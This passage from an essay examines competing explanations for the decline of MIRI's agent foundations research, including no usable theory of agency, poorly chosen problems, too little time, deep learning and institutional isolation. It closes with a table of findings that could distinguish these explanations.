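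Other researchers answered that a theory can be much simpler than the things it covers. A general theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth, so a theory of intelligence could be simpler than a description of a brain. But a theory of efficient reasoning may still be complex. The usual method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, and the known methods that take only about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4 are far more complicated. Similarly, a simple theory might describe reasoning with unlimited time but not the shortcuts needed when time is limited.

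Fitness is also a less clear example than it seems. Population genetics is an exact theory of how differences in fitness spread. In a simple model, a variant that gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring takes about 460 generations to grow from 1 percent of a population to half. The theory does not explain why the variant helps, so someone has to measure its effect. One participant in the debate was unsure whether a theory of rationality would be more like electromagnetism or population genetics. A theory like population genetics would be usable for alignment only if people could also measure a system's goals and beliefs.

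Ngo later changed his mind and now endorses something close to the view he had criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free" and thinks evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. He had been the best-known advocate of this explanation, but his original evidence still holds, because the minds people can study are as messy as they were in 2018.

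John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) gave a reason to look for exact definitions. It started from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. In his example, Soviet planners reward a nail factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones. When they reward total weight, they get heavy lumps. Developers who train a powerful system to produce whatever people label as good would have the same problem on a larger scale. Wentworth wanted definitions that hold up under optimization, and called them "True Names".

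He illustrated the idea with a device that leaks a radio signal. Requiring zero correlation between the leaked signal and the secret one does not guarantee secrecy. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret is 0. Requiring zero mutual information, a quantity from Shannon's theory of communication, ensures that no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the leak.

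Mutual information is one such definition, but there may be none for goals or corrigibility. Wentworth tests a definition by whether proofs and experiments both show that the systems it covers have the other properties people expect of them. Logical induction did well on the proofs, but nobody has shown that real reasoners come close to meeting its criterion.

Nobody has proved that the search is hopeless either. In *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Fernand0 complained that researchers had abandoned the programme without refuting it in principle. Fernand0's model was Immanuel Kant, who distinguished three concepts of God and argued that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence. A similar refutation, which Fernand0 did not claim to have, would list every level of abstraction at which one could define an agent and show that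 no definition has enough content to help with alignment.

### The choice of problems

Even if a theory of agency exists, MIRI may have studied the wrong kind of agent to find it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) argues that theorists erred by giving their agents too much computing power and letting them inspect one another's source code. Real agents have to choose quickly with limited computation, so they may never face the resulting paradoxes. A defender of the older problems compared them to non-Euclidean geometry. They describe a strange world of perfect predictors and known source code, but many features of ordinary decisions have counterparts there.

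In the discussion of his *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction", made a different complaint, that researchers had barely addressed basic questions such as what values are. He and the 2026 critic would replace the current problems with different ones, but if either is right, people who keep the aim and change the problems should make faster progress.

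### Too little time

Some of the programme's researchers never expected it to finish in time. When Abram Demski reviewed Ngo's 2018 essay, another researcher listed three beliefs that would justify Demski's work: that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this would help them build AI systems they understand, and that it would happen soon enough to affect real systems. Demski accepted the first belief, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. He continued mainly because the methods then in use seemed even less likely to succeed.

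In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares explained why hiring more people might not have helped. A hundred researchers can observe how AI systems behave at the same time, but conceptual work has to be done in sequence. In the worst case, it needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

Benson-Tilsen compared alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most experiments on current models are like making better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye, and most agent foundations research is like mathematicians "screwing around", which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He thought stopping the development of more capable AI was more important than alignment research, and that increasing human intelligence was also a better investment. When a reader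 asked him to debate someone more hopeful about agent foundations, he accepted but was not sure the two sides disagreed.

If time was the main obstacle, the research should have kept producing results until its support ended, and each should have brought the goal nearer. The first prediction fits MIRI's record in 2017 and the papers its former researchers have published since. The second is more doubtful, because Fernand0 wrote that none of the field's progress makes people feel closer to its goal. The mathematicians in Benson-Tilsen's analogy also still lack a crucial idea that nobody has identified, so he only partly supports the claim that the work was sound but slow.

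### Trained networks

Developers now train networks whose workings they do not understand, so a theory of how to design an agent has no obvious place in the process. Open Philanthropy's advisers warned in 2016 that the research would be least useful in this case. A critic of Alex Altair's 2025 essay on agent foundations pointed out that the field's main ideas predated the success of deep learning. The critic argued that if these ideas explain nothing about current AI systems or humans, they probably will not explain the first dangerous AI systems either.

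Some people also think trained systems have been easier to align than theorists feared. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that several earlier concerns do not apply to language models. Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple of ARIA lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The article still describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. One participant in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's advice said that nobody at Anthropic had a theory that would justify great confidence that its techniques would work on future models.

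MIRI did not think deep learning weakened its position. In a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Clara Collier complained that MIRI's central argument had not changed since Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded programs. A MIRI employee replied that alignment would be hard even if people understood the parts a machine was built from, and that it was harder when they did not. This reply defends MIRI's warnings better than it defends MIRI's research, because a theory of how to design a system's reasoning is little help when nobody designs that reasoning.

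Theorists answer that objection by arguing that trained systems may come to resemble ideal agents on their own. *Agents are dangerous* describes the structure of an ideal agent as instrumentally convergent, meaning that agents with many different goals have a reason to acquire it. *Two Graphs for why Agent Foundations is Important (according to me)* compares the process to gradient descent. An agent that plans well can plan to become a better planner, and if it repeats this step often enough, it may end up much like other agents that started differently.

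In 2018, a friend argued to Ngo that if someone made Ngo's mind vastly larger, the contradictions in his moral preferences would break it. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent could still be "weirdly modular", as humans are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up.

Soares himself expected the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no distinct goal. Their eventual behaviour would depend on how they resolved internal conflicts. Developers would therefore have to deal with these messy systems before any theory of ideal agents applied to them. Even if a system later became an ideal agent, the theory would imply only that it pursued some goal consistently, and people would still need to know which goal.

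Altair compared a theory of agency to computability theory, which applies to any computer, whatever it is made of. His critic suspected that computation was an unusually neat case, and that most intuitive ideas have no such theory. Wentworth warned in *The Plan* that the opposite approach is risky, because an approximation that works for one class of neural networks may fail for a bacterium or for the next kind of AI system.

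Ngo now thinks people can use a theory of agency to align a network that its developers trained without one. In *what just happened*, he blamed Paul Christiano for presenting alignment research on familiar machine learning methods as an alternative to understanding intelligence, which ruled out combining the two. The plan is coherent, but sceptics want the theory to predict something about present systems, and one compared agent foundations to string theory because it has not done so. A defender cited work in which Peter Bloem trained a network on data like that in Solomonoff induction and improved its later prediction of text. This is some evidence that the theory of prediction applies to real networks, but little evidence about agents, because the network was not pursuing a goal in the world.

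### Secrecy, isolation and one employer

A sound theory can also stall if the people working on it lack students, outside critics or secure jobs. Demski thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research, and the organizer who tried to help his team wanted it to have its own institution. If they are right, the work should recover once researchers can publish freely and raise their own money.

Isolation from universities made the ideas harder to share. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) gives the example of instructing an AI system in ordinary language. Machine learning researchers were used to specifying goals through reward functions, so the idea often made no sense to them. Elsewhere he criticized people in the alignment community for treating informal arguments as more decisive than they were, and for trying to win over sceptics instead of developing their ideas.

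Other employers also offered an alternative. Ngo describes how a more practical approach to alignment spread around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. Christiano predicted gradual progress and thought familiar methods might be enough to build advanced AI. When his predictions held up, people took this as support for OpenAI's research too. *Have we already lost?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now employs a majority of AI safety talent, weighted by skill, and that in 2024 it probably had the largest share but not a majority.

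Secrecy can explain only part of the retreat, because MIRI began moving towards it in 2017, and most reviewers were already unimpressed in 2016, when MIRI still published most of its work. Dependence on one outside funder is also a weak explanation for the years before 2024, because Open Philanthropy aimed to provide only about half of MIRI's budget and MIRI had other large donors. Dependence on one employer mattered more, because the whole team lost its jobs at once when MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations. This explains why the retreat was sudden, but not why the leaders lost hope.

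### A change of name

MIRI's withdrawal is well documented, but it does not show that the subject declined. One commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the research MIRI had funded would probably not achieve much, but had high hopes for natural abstractions, singular learning theory, computational mechanics and work on incomplete preferences. UK AISI supports research on some related questions under the heading of learning theory, where it treats many alignment failures as failures of learning. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* points out that even people who still use the name "agent foundations" disagree about what it covers.

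If the work moved, its problems and methods should have moved with it. Vanessa Kosoy's theory partly fits this prediction, because it addresses the old problems of world-models and decision theory but takes its standard of success from learning theory. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics do not fit, because their founders developed them for other purposes. The commenter believed that, of the four programmes, Soares and Yudkowsky had been familiar only with natural abstractions. Some of the old problems, such as trust between successive agents, still have only a handful of researchers working on them.

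The newer programmes have not clearly succeeded either. *Have we already lost?* concludes that neither heuristic arguments nor singular learning theory has paid off "in a massive way", although work on both continues. It also finds that improvised, empirical alignment has gone better than its author expected in 2024, which gives researchers another reason to leave theory altogether.

### Telling the explanations apart

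Several of these explanations strengthen one another. Secrecy is especially harmful to work that must be done in sequence, because an uncaught error can delay every later step. If a theory needs a new generation of researchers, those researchers need somewhere to learn it. Deep learning also made the deadline seem closer and changed the kind of system the theory had to cover.

Other explanations conflict with each other. If there is no useful theory of agency, the early work would have failed even with more time, and later programmes that seek such a theory will also fail, however well their institutions support them. If MIRI only chose the wrong problems, researchers could succeed by working on better ones.

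The low quality of much of the work does not settle the matter. *Bunk in AF* (2026), another post by Fernand0, imagines two people who agree that a lot of it is worthless. Alice thinks a young field will naturally produce failed attempts. Bob thinks there is no such field and wants to turn the useful parts into experimental research. More informative evidence would come from findings like these:

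| Possible finding | Explanations it would favour | Explanations it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about ideal agents leads engineers to an unknown fault in a trained model | Too little time; weak institutions | No theory to find; change in technology |
| Models pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable | Too little time | Change in technology |
| Researchers with secure jobs, students and freedom to publish do no better than MIRI did | No theory to find; badly chosen problems | Weak institutions |
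| AI systems do decades of theoretical work in a few years, but the old problems remain | No theory to find; badly chosen problems | Too little time |
| Later programmes succeed without using any theory of ideal agents | Change in technology; badly chosen problems | Change of name |

Researchers could now begin to test whether models become more consistent, but they would first need to agree on what to measure. Fernand0 quotes a discussion that includes a proposal to study the different properties people mean by "coherence" and which of them increase with capability. For example, a model might contradict itself less often in conversation but still not pursue a stable goal through a long task.
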